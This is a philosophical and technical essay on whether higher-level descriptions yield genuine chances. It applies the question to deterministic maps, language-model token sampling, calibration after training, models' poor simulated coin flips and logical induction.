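List and Pivato think this is a problem for their critics, because someone who calls every probability in a deterministic world epistemic can no longer distinguish the throw to come from the throw behind the barrier. That doesn't seem to follow. The distinction is real, but the critic can draw it without the word "chance" by saying that both probabilities express ignorance, of the launch in the first case and of the result in the second, and that looking over the barrier removes only the second kind.

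### Is it really a category mistake?

In a footnote, List and Pivato say that their collection of higher-level events has the same structure as part of the collection of lower-level events. "The next letter is A" corresponds to a set of number sequences, and it makes sense to ask how probable that set is given that the state is 2/7. That probability is undefined at the higher level because List and Pivato chose a function that excludes it. Kinney (2019), in *The problem of granularity for scientific explanation*, attacks the argument for higher-level chance on this point, using a formal account of how coarse and detailed descriptions of the same thing fit together.

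The two-letter map makes the charge of a category mistake look weaker still, although List and Pivato do not discuss this. Two different starting states can't give the same letters for ever, because the distance between them would double at every step until it was more than ½. A complete record therefore picks out exactly one starting state. "The state began at 1/7" translates without loss into the record A, A, B, B, A, B, B and so on for ever. A fact about the start of the process, when put in letters, is mostly a fact about its future.

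List and Pivato could use this to give a better reply. On any view, a reliable message from the future should override any known chance. At the level of letters, an exact measurement of the state is such a message, but anyone with a good enough instrument can get it now. The chance of ½ is a good guide for observers who can see only letters, just as the 50% chance of black was a good guide for gamblers who couldn't measure the wheel's speed.

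### Finer descriptions and different chances

List and Pivato argue that branching doesn't depend on the division into two halves, which a critic may also call arbitrary. If we divide the interval into four equal parts, we can name each one after the current letter and the next: AA, AB, BB, BA. From AA, the system can go to AA or AB, with a chance of ½ each. Any other division into a finite number of intervals (two or more) also gives branching. However fine the division, two states in the same part will normally drift apart until they are in different parts, even if that takes two million steps.

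Some branching always survives refinement, but the chance of a particular event may become 0 or 1. With two parts, the event "the next letter is A" has a chance of ½. With four, its chance is 0 or 1, because the current part determines the next letter. An observer who sees that the state is in AA, for example, knows that the next letter is A. With eight parts, the current part determines the next two letters, and the third is still open. Each refinement lets the observer predict one more letter.

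List and Pivato can accept this, because they claim only that chances exist relative to a level, not that any level is special. They add that even if we choose a level entirely because of our limitations, this doesn't make the chances subjective, because we don't get to decide which probabilities meet the requirements on chance at that level. They also think that in many cases we could not do without the higher level. Nobody can model the path of every particle in a few drops of dye in a tank of water, but the density of the dye follows a simple equation. The rule that sorts detailed states into higher-level ones may not even have a finite description, in which case somebody who knew every detail might still be unable to work out the higher-level facts.

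This is a fair answer to the charge of subjectivity, but it leaves open which number a forecaster should use. Handfield and Wilson (2014) describe a spectrum of chance functions that differ in which evidence counts as admissible. Eagle remarks that appeals to levels of description have "a rather epistemic flavour", understandably, since a better instrument can turn a chance of ½ into a chance of 1.

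Kinney argues that there is rarely one right level of detail for explaining something, so the choice should depend on a particular agent's decision and on the value of information, which is how much better the agent can expect to do with the information than without it. Suppose that someone can bet a dollar at even odds on the next letter in the two-letter map. The bettor breaks even on average with two parts but wins a dollar every time with four. If the bet is on the letter ten steps ahead, even 1,024 parts don't help, and the bettor needs 2,048 to win every time.

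### What remains in a digital machine

The claim about every finite division assumes that the state can be any number between 0 and 1. It fails for a computer, which has only finitely many states. The reasoning below is not in List and Pivato's paper.

A state with finitely many binary digits eventually reaches 0 and stays there. For example, 3/8 goes to 3/4, 1/2, 1 and then 0. Each step halves the denominator until the state reaches 1, so a fraction with denominator 2ⁿ in lowest terms reaches 1 after n steps and 0 after n + 1. From then on, every letter is A. The fraction 1/7 has infinitely many binary digits, so a computer has to round it. In the standard 64-bit format, the number nearest to 1/7 reaches 0 after 55 steps, although the exact 1/7 never does.

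With three binary digits there are nine states: 0, 1/8, 2/8 and so on up to 1. Their records still branch for a while.

| Record so far | Starting states that give it | Possible next letters |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0, 1/8, 1/4, 3/8, 1/2 | A or B |
| A, A | 0, 1/8, 1/4 | A or B |
| A, A, A | 0, 1/8 | A or B |
| A, A, A, A | 0 | A |
| A, B | 3/8, 1/2 | A |

The record A, B, B never occurs. Each of the nine states produces a different four-letter record, so an observer who knew the rule could predict everything after the fourth letter. If the nine states are counted equally, the probability that an opening A is followed by another A also changes, from ½ to 3/5.

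Something similar holds for any deterministic machine that has N states and receives no input. Whenever the record could have gone more than one way, the letter that appears rules out at least one starting state that was still possible. The record can therefore branch at most N − 1 times, and after that the past letters determine all the later ones. Branching like a fair coin uses up the states much faster, since half of them drop out each time. A machine with 64 bits of memory has 2⁶⁴ states, but that is enough for only 64 such branchings. (A pseudo-random generator with a 64-bit seed is under the same limit, however random its output looks.)

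List and Pivato wanted chances that don't depend on what observers can work out. Such chances can't rest on the fact that modern computers have too many bits, billions of them, for any observer to do the elimination in practice.

Branching can continue when a network receives new input. The support system from the first example receives new tickets all day. If the higher-level state records only that a billing ticket has arrived, the system may pass it on or answer it. Once the state includes the ticket's full text, greedy decoding leaves only one possible action, apart from the rounding effects of other users' requests. Whether a higher-level description leaves a network's action open therefore depends on the description and the network, whereas branching is guaranteed for the map on the full interval.

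The digital level is itself a coarse-graining. Voltages in a chip vary continuously, and engineers choose the ranges that count as 0 and 1 so that small fluctuations almost never affect the next digital state. This coarser description removes branching. List and Pivato prove more generally that any deterministic system could be a coarse description of an indeterministic one.

List and Pivato also prove the reverse. Their example is a lower-level world that consists of a book and a clock. The book contains the complete history of the higher-level world, and the clock shows how far that history has got. Nothing in the lower-level world is random, yet the history in the book could be any sequence of coin tosses. A program that reads its "random" numbers from a stored list works much like this. They use the example to argue that determinism at one level implies nothing about the levels above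 or below, not to suggest that nature contains such a book.

### Neural networks as agents

List applies the idea to AI in *Can AI systems have free will?* (2024). He says a system has free will if it is an intentional agent, has alternative possibilities to choose from, and has causal control over what it does. An intentional agent acts towards goals on the basis of states such as beliefs and desires, and it has causal control if those states make the difference to what it does.

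List answers the obvious objection, that the underlying algorithms are deterministic, by arguing that "possible" means different things at different levels. Only one action is possible given the exact state of every logic gate, but more than one may be possible given only the system's state as an agent. List earlier defined an agent-level state as the state of an agent and its large-scale surroundings as a theory of agency describes them, a definition that Why Evolution Is True's *Once more* (2019) quotes and criticises.

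Gebharter (2020), in *Free will as a higher-level phenomenon?*, tries to show that the alternatives disappear once the physical facts are taken into account. His example has three possible physical histories and an agent whose state is either 0 or 1 at each of three times.

| Physical history | Probability | Agent's states |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0.2 | 0, 0, 0 |
| Second | 0.3 | 1, 1, 0 |
| Third | 0.5 | 1, 1, 1 |

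An agent that is in state 1 at the middle time seems to have two possible futures. It moves to 0 with probability 0.3/(0.3 + 0.5) = 0.375 and stays at 1 with probability 0.625. But Gebharter argues that the world is actually in one physical state, so one of the three histories should have a probability of 1, and the agent has only one future. On his view, the probabilities 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5 describe somebody's ignorance of the physical state, which might explain why an agent feels free but not how it could be free.

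The arithmetic is right, but the last step puts a physical fact into an agent-level probability, which List and Pivato refuse to do. Gebharter therefore needs a separate reason to think that the physical state matters to what an agent can do. Wright (2022) offers one in *Compatibilist Libertarianism*, arguing that our ordinary judgments about what people can do take account of physical facts. Wright accepts that List's model is coherent but doubts that its sense of "possible" is the one that matters for moral responsibility.

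In Gebharter's example, the agent-level histories show that both futures are possible, but they don't determine the probability of 0.375. That number comes from the weights on the physical histories, so if those weights measure ignorance, 0.375 does too. A defender of agent-level chance needs another source for the number, perhaps laws or stable frequencies at the agent level, to show that the two futures have chances as well as being possible.

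### Once beliefs and goals are fixed

Whether there is branching at the agent level also depends on what the agent-level state includes. Suppose the support system's state includes its options, its reading of the ticket and its aim of avoiding mistakes. If, under the theory of agency, an agent takes whichever option best serves its aims, and passing the ticket on serves them best, then only that action can follow.

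In List's own examples, the alternative seems open because we allow the person's preferences to vary. With the preferences fixed, the probability of the predicted act is close to 1. List prefers non-alcoholic drinks and always orders one in restaurants, so his friends can predict his order, but he still regards it as a genuine choice. Martin Luther is supposed to have refused to withdraw his criticism of the Church with the words "Here I stand; I can do no other". List thinks that Luther *could* have done otherwise, but only by abandoning his values.

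List is happy with this result, since he holds that a free agent can be predictable. But it limits how useful his account is for interpreting probabilities, because an option can be available to an agent without having any real chance of being chosen. List and Pivato's chances also depend on the whole higher-level history, which presumably includes the agent's preferences.

His condition of causal control leaves even less room for chance. On his account, an intention causes an act if the agent would not have acted without it and would still have acted with it in similar circumstances. So if the agent-level state includes the intention, the act more or less follows. The better a system satisfies this condition, the less uncertainty someone who knows its intentions will have about its acts. Non-trivial chances could still exist before the system forms an intention, when two options are equally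 good, or if the correct theory of agency has a random element.

A language model's answers can change with the wording of a prompt. If two prompts put the model in the same agent-level state and it acts differently, then that state leaves the act open. But List mentions the same inconsistency as a reason to doubt that these models have stable beliefs, though he thinks they may have them, since an accurate picture of the world is useful for predicting text. The more a model's behaviour depends on wording, the less reason there is to describe it in terms of beliefs and goals.

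List doesn't extend free will to every program that compares options. A chess computer considers its legal moves and picks the best, but one can describe it equally well as a rule that leads from each position to exactly one next position. Saying that the computer chooses adds nothing to that description, so List sees no reason to credit it with free will. He thinks the answer could be different for a system so complex that we can't, in practice, explain it without referring to beliefs and goals.

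This seems to make a network's alternatives depend on how well people understand it. If researchers found a simple non-agential explanation of the support system, the system would lose its alternatives even though its weights hadn't changed. List can reply that the usefulness of an explanation is only evidence that a system is an agent. On that view, the researchers would have discovered that the system never had alternatives.

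Anyone with the support system's log can check how far a description of a ticket determines what the system does, by collecting the tickets that fit the description and counting how often the system passes them on. For billing tickets as a group, the share was 90%. But if the system passes on *every* billing ticket it classifies as a complaint, someone who knows that a billing ticket was classified that way should forecast a probability of 1 that the system passes it on.

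## A language model choosing its next token

The support system's log shows how often an action follows a given kind of ticket. A language model also outputs a probability for each token it might write next, so we can compare these probabilities with what the model then writes.

### From scores to a token

A language model writes one token at a time. A token is a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. At each step the network reads the text so far and gives every token in its vocabulary a score. The softmax formula turns the scores into probabilities:

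pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T),

where zᵢ is the score of token i and T is the temperature, a positive number that the operator chooses. The exponential makes every value positive, and dividing by the total makes them sum to one. With only two possible tokens, scored 2 and 1, the formula gives:

| Temperature | First token (score 2) | Second token (score 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.62 | 0.38 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.27 |
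| 0.5 | 0.88 | 0.12 |
| Approaching 0 | 1 | 0 |

Only the gap between the scores matters, so scores of 102 and 101 would give the same table. A low temperature widens the gap and a high one narrows it. A temperature of zero would make the formula divide by zero, so programs treat that setting as an instruction to decode greedily.

When sampling at temperature 1, the program writes the first token if its pseudo-random draw is below 0.73 and the second token otherwise. It then repeats the process with that token added to the text. Many programs also drop unlikely tokens before the draw. Top-p sampling, for example, keeps the most probable tokens until their probabilities add up to at least p. If p is 0.7, the first token is enough by itself, so the program always writes it, even though it is nominally sampling.

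### What makes a number pseudo-random

Cryptographers define a pseudo-random generator by what nobody can do to it. The generator G turns a seed of n random bits into a longer string of bits. It counts as pseudo-random if no efficient test can tell its output from true randomness. A test D is a program that reads a string and answers 1 or 0, and it is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of n. For every such test, the difference

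|P(D(G(s)) = 1) − P(D(r) = 1)|

must be negligible, where s is a random seed and r is a truly random string as long as G(s). "Negligible" means that the difference shrinks faster than one divided by any power of n as the seeds get longer.

The word "efficient" is essential, because a slow test can always succeed by trying all 2ⁿ seeds. An observer of a finite machine could eventually predict everything it does by the same process of elimination. The definition allows such a calculation to exist, provided it takes too long.

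An equivalent requirement is that no efficient program can read the earlier bits and predict the next one noticeably better than by guessing. With a good generator, a forecaster who knew the weights, the prompt, the generator's code and every earlier draw, but not the seed, would have no practical way to improve on 0.73. That makes it much harder to improve on than the 50% for black on a roulette wheel, which a forecaster can beat by accurately measuring the speeds of the ball and wheel. But the probability still depends on what observers can compute, so it isn't the kind of chance that List and Pivato wanted.

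A proof that any generator meets this definition would also prove P ≠ NP, a famous conjecture in computer science. Everyday software often uses weaker generators. The Mersenne Twister, the default generator in the programming language Python, passes most statistical tests, but anyone who sees 624 consecutive outputs can work out all the later ones. This makes it unsafe for cryptography but hardly matters for sampling text, where nobody is trying to predict the draws.

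### Calibrated for its own draws

When the program samples its next token, the probability 0.73 is calibrated for the model's own actions almost by construction. Over 1,000 steps where the first token has this probability, the program writes it about 730 times, give or take 14. If the probability varies from step to step, the expected count is the sum of the probabilities, so Höltgen's condition for calibration holds apart from the noise in the draws.

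A model needs no knowledge of the world to be calibrated for its own draws. A network with random weights, which writes gibberish, is as well calibrated in this sense as the best model. The calibration also holds for any reference class chosen without looking at the draws or the seed, such as billing tickets, tickets that arrive on Tuesdays, or repeats of a single prompt. The forecaster who gave every ticket 70% was not calibrated for every such class.

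Token frequencies match the recorded probabilities by construction only if the sampler used those probabilities. If a log records probabilities at temperature 1 while the sampler runs at 0.5, the token recorded at 0.73 will appear 88% of the time.

As with the ticket system, none of this holds under greedy decoding, where the 0.73 token appears every time.

People usually care more about a model's answer than its exact wording, and greedy decoding can choose a token that doesn't express the most probable answer. Suppose a model can reply to a request with "Yes" (0.40), "No" (0.35) or "Nope" (0.25). It refuses 60% of the time under sampling but always agrees under greedy decoding, because the probability of refusing is divided between two wordings.

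### Greedy decoding on a real server

Greedy decoding can produce different outputs from the same prompt, even though it involves no random sampling. In September 2025, Thinking Machines sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times to Qwen3-235B, a large open-weight model, at temperature 0. The completions, each 1,000 tokens long, included 80 different versions, and the most common appeared 78 times. All of them were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, they diverged, with 992 saying that Feynman was born in "Queens, New York" and 8 saying "New York City".

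The cause is rounding, which depends on the order of addition. That order changes with the size of the batch, the group of requests that the server handles together. In a large batch, each processor on the graphics chip can add up a whole sum by itself, but in a small one that would leave some processors idle, so the program splits one sum between several of them and combines the parts afterwards. A busy server and a quiet one therefore round differently. Many engineers had blamed the chip's parallel processors, which can finish in an unpredictable order, but when Thinking Machines ran the same matrix multiplication repeatedly on such a chip, it gave exactly the same bits each time.

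Thinking Machines rewrote the operations so that they always add numbers in the same order, whatever the batch size. All 1,000 completions were then identical. In a separate speed test on a smaller model, a job that normally took 26 seconds took 55 with the first version of the fix and 42 after some improvement.

Rounding errors are small, so they can change a greedy choice only when the two highest scores are nearly tied. The model must therefore have given the two continuations similar probabilities where the outputs split at token 103, yet one continuation appeared 124 times as often as the other. The rarer one's 0.8% frequency depended mostly on server traffic, and it could well have been different at another time of day with the same weights and prompt.

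Repeatable output has since become easier to get because SGLang and vLLM, two widely used programs for running language models, both adopted the approach. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes the SGLang version. *LLM-42* (2026) reported that people still used the feature mainly for debugging and verification, and found that a single request for deterministic output could slow down every other request in its batch and cut the server's total output by 56%.

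The slowdown may not be an obstacle for much longer. In *Detent*, Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026) measured the deterministic modes of both programs at 1.67 to 10.3 times the normal time per token, compared with 1.04 to 1.17 times for their own method. They noticed that many of the fast operations already give the same result for any batch size, and that results vary because the programs switch between operations as the batch changes. An operator still has to turn on deterministic execution, so a user who sets the temperature to 0 can't assume that the answer will repeat.

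### What the number forecasts

A language model first learns from text alone, in a stage called pretraining. At each position in the training text, the model pays a penalty of −log p, where p is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. Suppose that the first token follows in 73% of similar contexts and the second in 27%. A model that gives the first token probability q pays on average

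−0.73 log q − 0.27 log(1 − q).

The expected loss is lowest at q = 0.73, where it is 0.58 (using natural logarithms). At q = 0.9 it rises to 0.70, and at q = 1 it is infinite. Training therefore pushes the probabilities towards the frequencies in the text.

After pretraining, a token's probability of 0.73 is a forecast about what a writer would put next, not about the model's own behaviour. Sampling uses that forecast as the odds that the model itself picks the token, so the same number is calibrated for both the writer's text and the model's choice.

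A language model can also be calibrated about whether its answer is right. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) sampled many answers to each question and grouped those with the same meaning, so that "Paris" and "It's Paris" counted as one answer. They took the share of samples in the largest group as the model's confidence. Models that had only been pretrained were well calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence. On questions where 70% of the samples agreed, for example, the shared answer was right about 70% of the time. This held across several families of models with between 0.5 and 70 billion parameters.

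Nakkiran and colleagues explain this by what training would otherwise leave undone. If a model were right only 60% of the time when 70% of its samples agreed, it could lower its penalty by shifting some probability away from its favourite answer in all such cases. Training should find an improvement that simple, provided that the model can tell in advance how its answers will be distributed. A model that reasons at length before answering often can't, and the calibration did break down when pretrained models reasoned step by step. (The proof covers only part of this argument. The rest is a conjecture that fits the experiments.)

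Good calibration doesn't guarantee good answers. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum et al., 2025) points out that a model that has learned nothing, and gives every possible string the same probability, scores perfectly on the paper's measure of calibration. If the training text never mentions a person's birthday, a calibrated model should give each date a probability of about 1 in 365, so a date sampled from that forecast will almost certainly be wrong.

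### Why training by reward uses random actions

Developers usually then train the model by reinforcement learning, in which it produces answers, a program or person scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The model is now a policy, and the aim is to maximise its average reward. This training almost always uses a stochastic policy, for two reasons.

One reason to sample actions is exploration. A model that always takes its top-scored action gets no data on what the others would have earned. If the support system initially scores answering billing tickets itself slightly above passing them on, and decodes greedily, it will never learn that passing them on works better.

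The other is that training needs to know which way to adjust the scores. Go back to the tokens scored 2 and 1, and suppose that the second is the right answer, with a reward of 1, while the first earns nothing. Under greedy decoding the average reward is 0. Raising the second score from 1 to 1.1 leaves it at 0, and so does any other small change, until the second score overtakes the first and the reward jumps to 1. Under sampling, the same small change raises the average reward from 0.269 to 0.289. In general, if J is the average reward, p₁ and p₂ are the two probabilities at temperature 1, and R₁ and R₂ are the rewards, then

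∂J/∂z₂ = p₁p₂(R₂ − R₁).

The trainer can learn by trial and error, without knowing R₁ and R₂ in advance, because the same slope is the average of a product it can compute from each sampled action. That product is the reward times the slope of the logarithm of the action's probability.

GRPO, a popular training method, depends on variety in the model's answers. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) explains that the model writes a group of answers to the same question, and the method compares each answer's reward with the group's average. If the answers are all the same, they all earn the average reward, and the model learns nothing from the question.

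Those rounding errors also affect training. The program that trains the model and the program that samples from it often add numbers in different orders, so the trainer has slightly wrong probabilities for the actions it is learning from. In an experiment by Thinking Machines, training collapsed partway through without a correction for this mismatch, but ran smoothly when the two programs computed exactly the same probabilities. Xin and colleagues report the same contrast.

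The randomness tends to use itself up, however. As with Wagner and Abend's biased coin, a model scored only on correct answers does best by always giving the likelier one, whereas pretraining on the coin's results would lead it to give "heads" a probability of 0.7. Reward for correct answers therefore favours certainty, and *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) notes that such training can indeed leave most of the probability on a single output. (It is different when somebody else is trying to predict the action, since an agent may then do better by randomising.)

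### After training by reward

After this training, a model's probabilities still give the right odds for the tokens it samples, but they become a less reliable guide to whether its answers are correct. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) recorded the average confidence of Qwen3-8B rising from about 0.88 to above 0.98 over a run of GRPO on mathematics problems. The model's accuracy also improved, but it became excessively confident even in its wrong answers.

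Nakkiran and colleagues found that models trained further after pretraining were not reliably calibrated in any style of answer, however short. *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs* (2026) compared GRPO with training on worked examples. GRPO improved accuracy more but left the models overconfident, while training on worked examples gave much better calibration.

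Some of the miscalibration may come from the chat format. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) observes that researchers had tested these models only as assistants replying to a user, so nobody knew whether they would be just as overconfident outside a conversation. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) reports that the models are significantly more confident in an answer when it appears as their own than when the same answer comes from the user.

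Scoring could be changed to discourage guessing. Kalai and colleagues blame benchmarks that give "I don't know" the same score as a wrong answer, which makes guessing the best policy. Another remedy is to have the model state its confidence separately and to penalize it when that confidence is inaccurate. The model can then commit to one answer while reporting that it is only 70% sure, so its reported confidence no longer has to equal its probability of giving that answer.

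### Asking a model to flip a coin

In the cases so far, the model's output probabilities were a by-product of training. A user can also specify them, for example by asking for heads with probability 0.3. The output probabilities then need to match the instruction.

Language models asked to make a random choice usually don't match the requested probabilities. *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian* (2025) asked for a coin flip in 50 different wordings and found that every model leaned towards heads. *Large Language Models Are Bad Dice Players* (Zhao, Du and Wang, 2026) asked 11 models for single draws from 15 distributions, with 1,000 separate requests for each. Ten of the models failed the statistical test on all 15 distributions. When asked to output 1 with probability 0.7 and 0 otherwise, seven models missed the target by about 0.3, which is the error a model would make by answering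 1 every time.

Models did better when they wrote all 1,000 draws in one reply, because they could adjust later draws to correct for earlier ones. Even then, the best model passed the test for only 40% of the distributions.

The wording of the prompt affects a good deal how closely a model's simulated coin flips match the requested odds. *Flipping Against All Odds* (Xiao, Zenn and colleagues, 2025) tested every probability from 0% to 100% in one-point steps, with 100 requests for each. Llama 3.1 missed the target by an average of 25 percentage points when the prompt gave only the probability of a 1, and by 12 when it gave the probabilities of both outcomes. Yet the same model was good at judging whether a set of flips had come from a coin with given odds.

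Failures like these can do harm. Gu, De and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs*, told models to act as a security patrol that inspects one of four servers, choosing each with equal probability so that an attacker couldn't exploit the pattern. Over 1,024 separate requests, Gemini 3.1 Pro inspected them at these rates:

| Server | Instruction | Inspected |
|---|---|---|
| A | 25% | 0.2% |
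| B | 25% | 29.7% |
| C | 25% | 70.0% |
| D | 25% | 0.1% |

An attacker who noticed this and targeted server D would succeed 99.9% of the time, compared with 75% against a patrol that followed its instructions.

Raising the temperature didn't solve the problem, and later training seems to make it worse. When asked for a random digit without any reasoning, the pretrained version of OLMo 3 gave each digit a probability between 6% and 14%. The version trained to reason gave the digit 3 a probability of 69%.

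When a model reasons before answering, the probability of the final token is a poor estimate of how likely the model was to choose that answer, because the reasoning has usually determined the answer by then. The model might write "C" with probability 0.99 on one run and "B" with probability 0.99 on the next. The overall probability of C is an average over all the reasoning the model might have written, and the practical way to estimate it is to run the model many times and count how often it answers C.

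*UnpredictaBench* (Abaskohi, Dabiriaghdam and colleagues, June 2026) found similar results in a larger test. It set 448 sampling tasks and counted a task as passed if a lenient statistical test couldn't distinguish 100 of the model's answers from the real distribution. No model passed 40% of the tasks. GPT-5.4 passed 15% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 passed 5%, while Qwen-3.5-2B, a far smaller model, passed 18%. Newer models may do better, but among those tested, general ability didn't guarantee good sampling.

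### Supplying the randomness

These models can do the arithmetic that sampling requires, so their failures at sampling have another cause. Gu and colleagues gave one model the random number 0.639 and asked it to choose evenly among seven colours. It multiplied by seven, rounded 4.47 down to 4 and, counting from zero, correctly picked purple. When each request included a new random number, all but the smallest models they tried could choose evenly from a list.

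Letting the model run code can solve this, but only if the random seed changes between runs. In the same experiments, models wrote sensible code that called a standard random number function but got a fixed set of results, apparently because the environment started with the same seed every time. Taking the seed from the clock fixed the problem, though not every model followed the instruction to do that.

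Misaki and Akiba (2025), in *String Seed of Thought*, use no outside randomness. They prompt the model to write a random-looking string and then compute its choice from the string. Suppose the model must choose heads with probability 0.3 and writes "k7Q". The standard character codes are 107, 55 and 81, which add up to 243. Dividing by 10 leaves a remainder of 3. If remainders 0 to 2 mean heads and 3 to 9 mean tails, the model chooses tails.

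The string doesn't have to be very random, because combining many characters washes out their biases. Say that each character's code is odd with probability 0.7, independently of the others. The sum of n codes is then even with probability

(1 + (−0.4)ⁿ)/2.

That is 30% for one character but 50.005% for ten. Misaki and Akiba prove more general results, including one for strings whose characters depend on each other.

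They tested five models on several tasks, with ten rounds of 100 requests for each. With an ordinary prompt, GPT-4o answered tails all 1,000 times for a coin with a 30% chance of heads, since only an unbroken run of tails would produce the score they report. With the string method, GPT-4o's results were typically within about 12 percentage points of the target. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons at length, did about as well as a pseudo-random generator. The method also let DeepSeek-R1 hold its own at rock-paper-scissors against programs designed to exploit patterns.

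The randomness still comes from the token sampler. With greedy decoding and an identical prompt, the model would write the same string and make the same choice every time, apart from rounding differences. Misaki and Akiba tried greedy decoding with a changing prompt by having a model write 100 strings one after another in the same session. The longer the model reasoned, the harder the strings were to compress. It was in effect acting as a pseudo-random generator whose state was the text so far, although being hard to compress is a much weaker property than passing every efficient test for randomness.

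*Mutual Debiasing via Dual-Seed Comparison for Probabilistic Sampling in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that the method is flawed because models repeat patterns in their strings, and these patterns carry over into the choices. It proposes comparing two strings instead. Misaki and Akiba themselves report that small models often get the arithmetic wrong, and that a model may use only the first character of its string. If it does, any bias in that character also biases the answer.

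Training can also correct the output probabilities directly. In *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models*, Baldelli, Kuriakose and colleagues (2026) trained 12 models on requests for random numbers from known distributions. One method gave the model the correct probability for every possible next token, and the other showed it many sampled answers. Both typically cut the error by half to three quarters, even on kinds of distribution left out of training. The models also gave more varied answers to requests such as naming a random city, although some got worse at arithmetic.

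## Forecasting outcomes that are already fixed

A sampled token depends on a seed that the forecaster hasn't seen, but an outcome can be uncertain even when nothing is hidden from the forecaster. The definition of π determines its 10¹⁰⁰th decimal digit, yet it would be reasonable for anyone betting on that digit to give each value from 0 to 9 a probability of 10%. Similarly, someone who has a greedy network's weights, the ticket and everything else in the complete state s has enough information to determine the network's action, but doesn't know what it is before running the program.

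*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) distinguishes two kinds of uncertainty about what a computer will output when we know its program. We have empirical uncertainty when we don't know the input, which might depend on a coin toss we didn't see, and only observation can remove it. Logical uncertainty, which we can remove by thinking alone, remains when we know the input but haven't worked out the result, such as whether the 87,653rd digit of π is odd or even.

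### Where the 10% comes from

The 10% is based on a conjecture. Mathematicians suspect that π is normal in base ten, which means that every block of digits occurs as often as it would in a random sequence. According to Eurasia Review's *Pi*, which covers results as recent as April 2026, this is still unproved. A decimal can go on for ever without repeating and still not be normal. For example, 0.1010010001…, in which each run of zeros is one longer than the last, never repeats and never contains a 7.

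OpenAI recently proved a different fact about π, that its irrationality exponent is 2, as it is for almost all real numbers (Cook, 2026, *Irrationality exponent of π*). The exponent measures how closely fractions can approximate a number. For large enough n, a run of zeros starting right after the nth digit of π can't be much longer than n digits, because cutting π off just before the run would give a fraction closer to π than an exponent of 2 allows. But this small constraint doesn't settle how often sevens occur.

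The evidence for 10% is that the known digits look random and nobody has found a useful shortcut to the distant ones. People have computed 314 trillion digits, and each of the ten trillion possible blocks of 13 digits appears in the first 294.4 trillion. In a random sequence, the last block would appear after about 305 trillion digits on average, give or take 13 trillion. One method computes base-16 digits of π without the earlier ones, but the work still grows with the position, so it doesn't help with the 10¹⁰⁰th.

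### A market in mathematical claims

Standard probability theory doesn't allow a credence of 10% here. If A implies B, B must be at least as probable as A. Suppose the digit is a 7. Then "1 + 1 = 2" implies "the digit is a 7", since both follow from the axioms of arithmetic. A perfectly coherent reasoner must therefore be as sure of the digit as of 1 + 1 = 2. By the same argument, a network's action has a probability of 0 or 1 once the reasoner knows s, even if the reasoner has no time to run the network.

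The usual argument for coherence is that an incoherent agent will accept a Dutch book, a set of bets that guarantees a loss. But a bookie who knows the digit can also take money from anyone who assigns it a probability of 10%. Avoiding losses to every such bookie would require knowing all of mathematics. Garrabrant and colleagues require only that a reasoner avoid unlimited losses to bookies whose strategies an efficient program could carry out.

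They imagine a market that opens once a day:

1. A theorem-prover adds to a growing list of proved statements. On day n, the list might contain everything with a proof of at most n characters.
2. The market sets a price for every mathematical statement. A share pays $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 10 cents represents a credence of 10%.
3. Traders buy and sell at those prices. Each trader is a program whose running time on day n is at most some fixed power of n.

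A trader exploits the market if its possible winnings grow without limit while its possible losses stay within a fixed bound. "Possible" here means not yet ruled out by the list of proved statements. The market's prices form a logical inductor if no efficient trader exploits the market. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a program can compute such prices. For any single trader, there are prices at which it has nothing to gain by trading, so the program combines more and more traders into one and looks for prices at which the combined trader has almost nothing to gain.

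Suppose each share pays $1 if a certain distant digit is a 7, the price stays at 15 cents, and one in ten of these statements is true. A trader who sells a share in each statement earns 15 cents per share and pays out 10 cents on average. The trader can limit its losses by waiting for old bets to settle before making many new ones, while its profits grow without limit. If the price stays at 5 cents, the trader can do the same by buying shares. So a logical inductor's price can't stay at either level.

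A sequence of statements is pseudo-random with frequency p if, in the long run, a fraction p of the statements picked by any efficient rule are true, even when the rule uses the market's prices. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that, for such a sequence, the price of the nth statement on day n approaches p. Their example is "the nth digit of π is a 7", but a trader on day n has enough time to compute that digit, so the market's prices would have to come to reflect the actual digits. "The 10ⁿth digit of π is a 7" works better, because no known method can compute that digit in time.

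The theorem doesn't prove that π's digits are pseudo-random in this sense. If they aren't, a logical inductor's prices will eventually reflect any pattern that an efficient trader could bet on. The inductor often learns such patterns long before it can check the individual cases. If a network passes on every complaint, for example, the price of "the network will pass on this complaint" should approach $1 even if running the network to check would take too long.

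A probability between 0 and 1 can therefore be appropriate for a computation whose inputs are all known, but that probability depends on how much computing the traders can do. The guarantee also applies only in the long run, so it gives no assurance about the price on any particular day, and the bounds on how long the long run is are poor. Garrabrant and colleagues call their algorithm impractical.

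### Expecting to be calibrated

An older guarantee concerns calibration. Suppose that a forecaster has coherent credences about an endless sequence of events, and write yᵢ = 1 if the event happens on day i and yᵢ = 0 if it doesn't. Each day the forecaster learns the previous outcomes and announces

pᵢ = C(yᵢ = 1 | y₁, …, yᵢ₋₁).

We can choose some of the days by any rule that uses only the earlier outcomes and the forecasts so far, including that day's. The rule might pick every day with a forecast of 0.7, or every day after two events in a row. In 1982 the statistician Philip Dawid proved that, if the rule picks infinitely many days, a coherent forecaster must be certain that the average of yᵢ − pᵢ over the chosen days will approach zero. Coherent forecasters are therefore certain that they will be calibrated in the long run.

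This is because each day's error has an expected value of zero, given the forecaster's own credences. If the forecast is 0.7, the error is 0.3 with credence 0.7 and −0.7 with credence 0.3, which average to zero. The average error then shrinks as the number of days grows, like the average winnings per round in a fair game.

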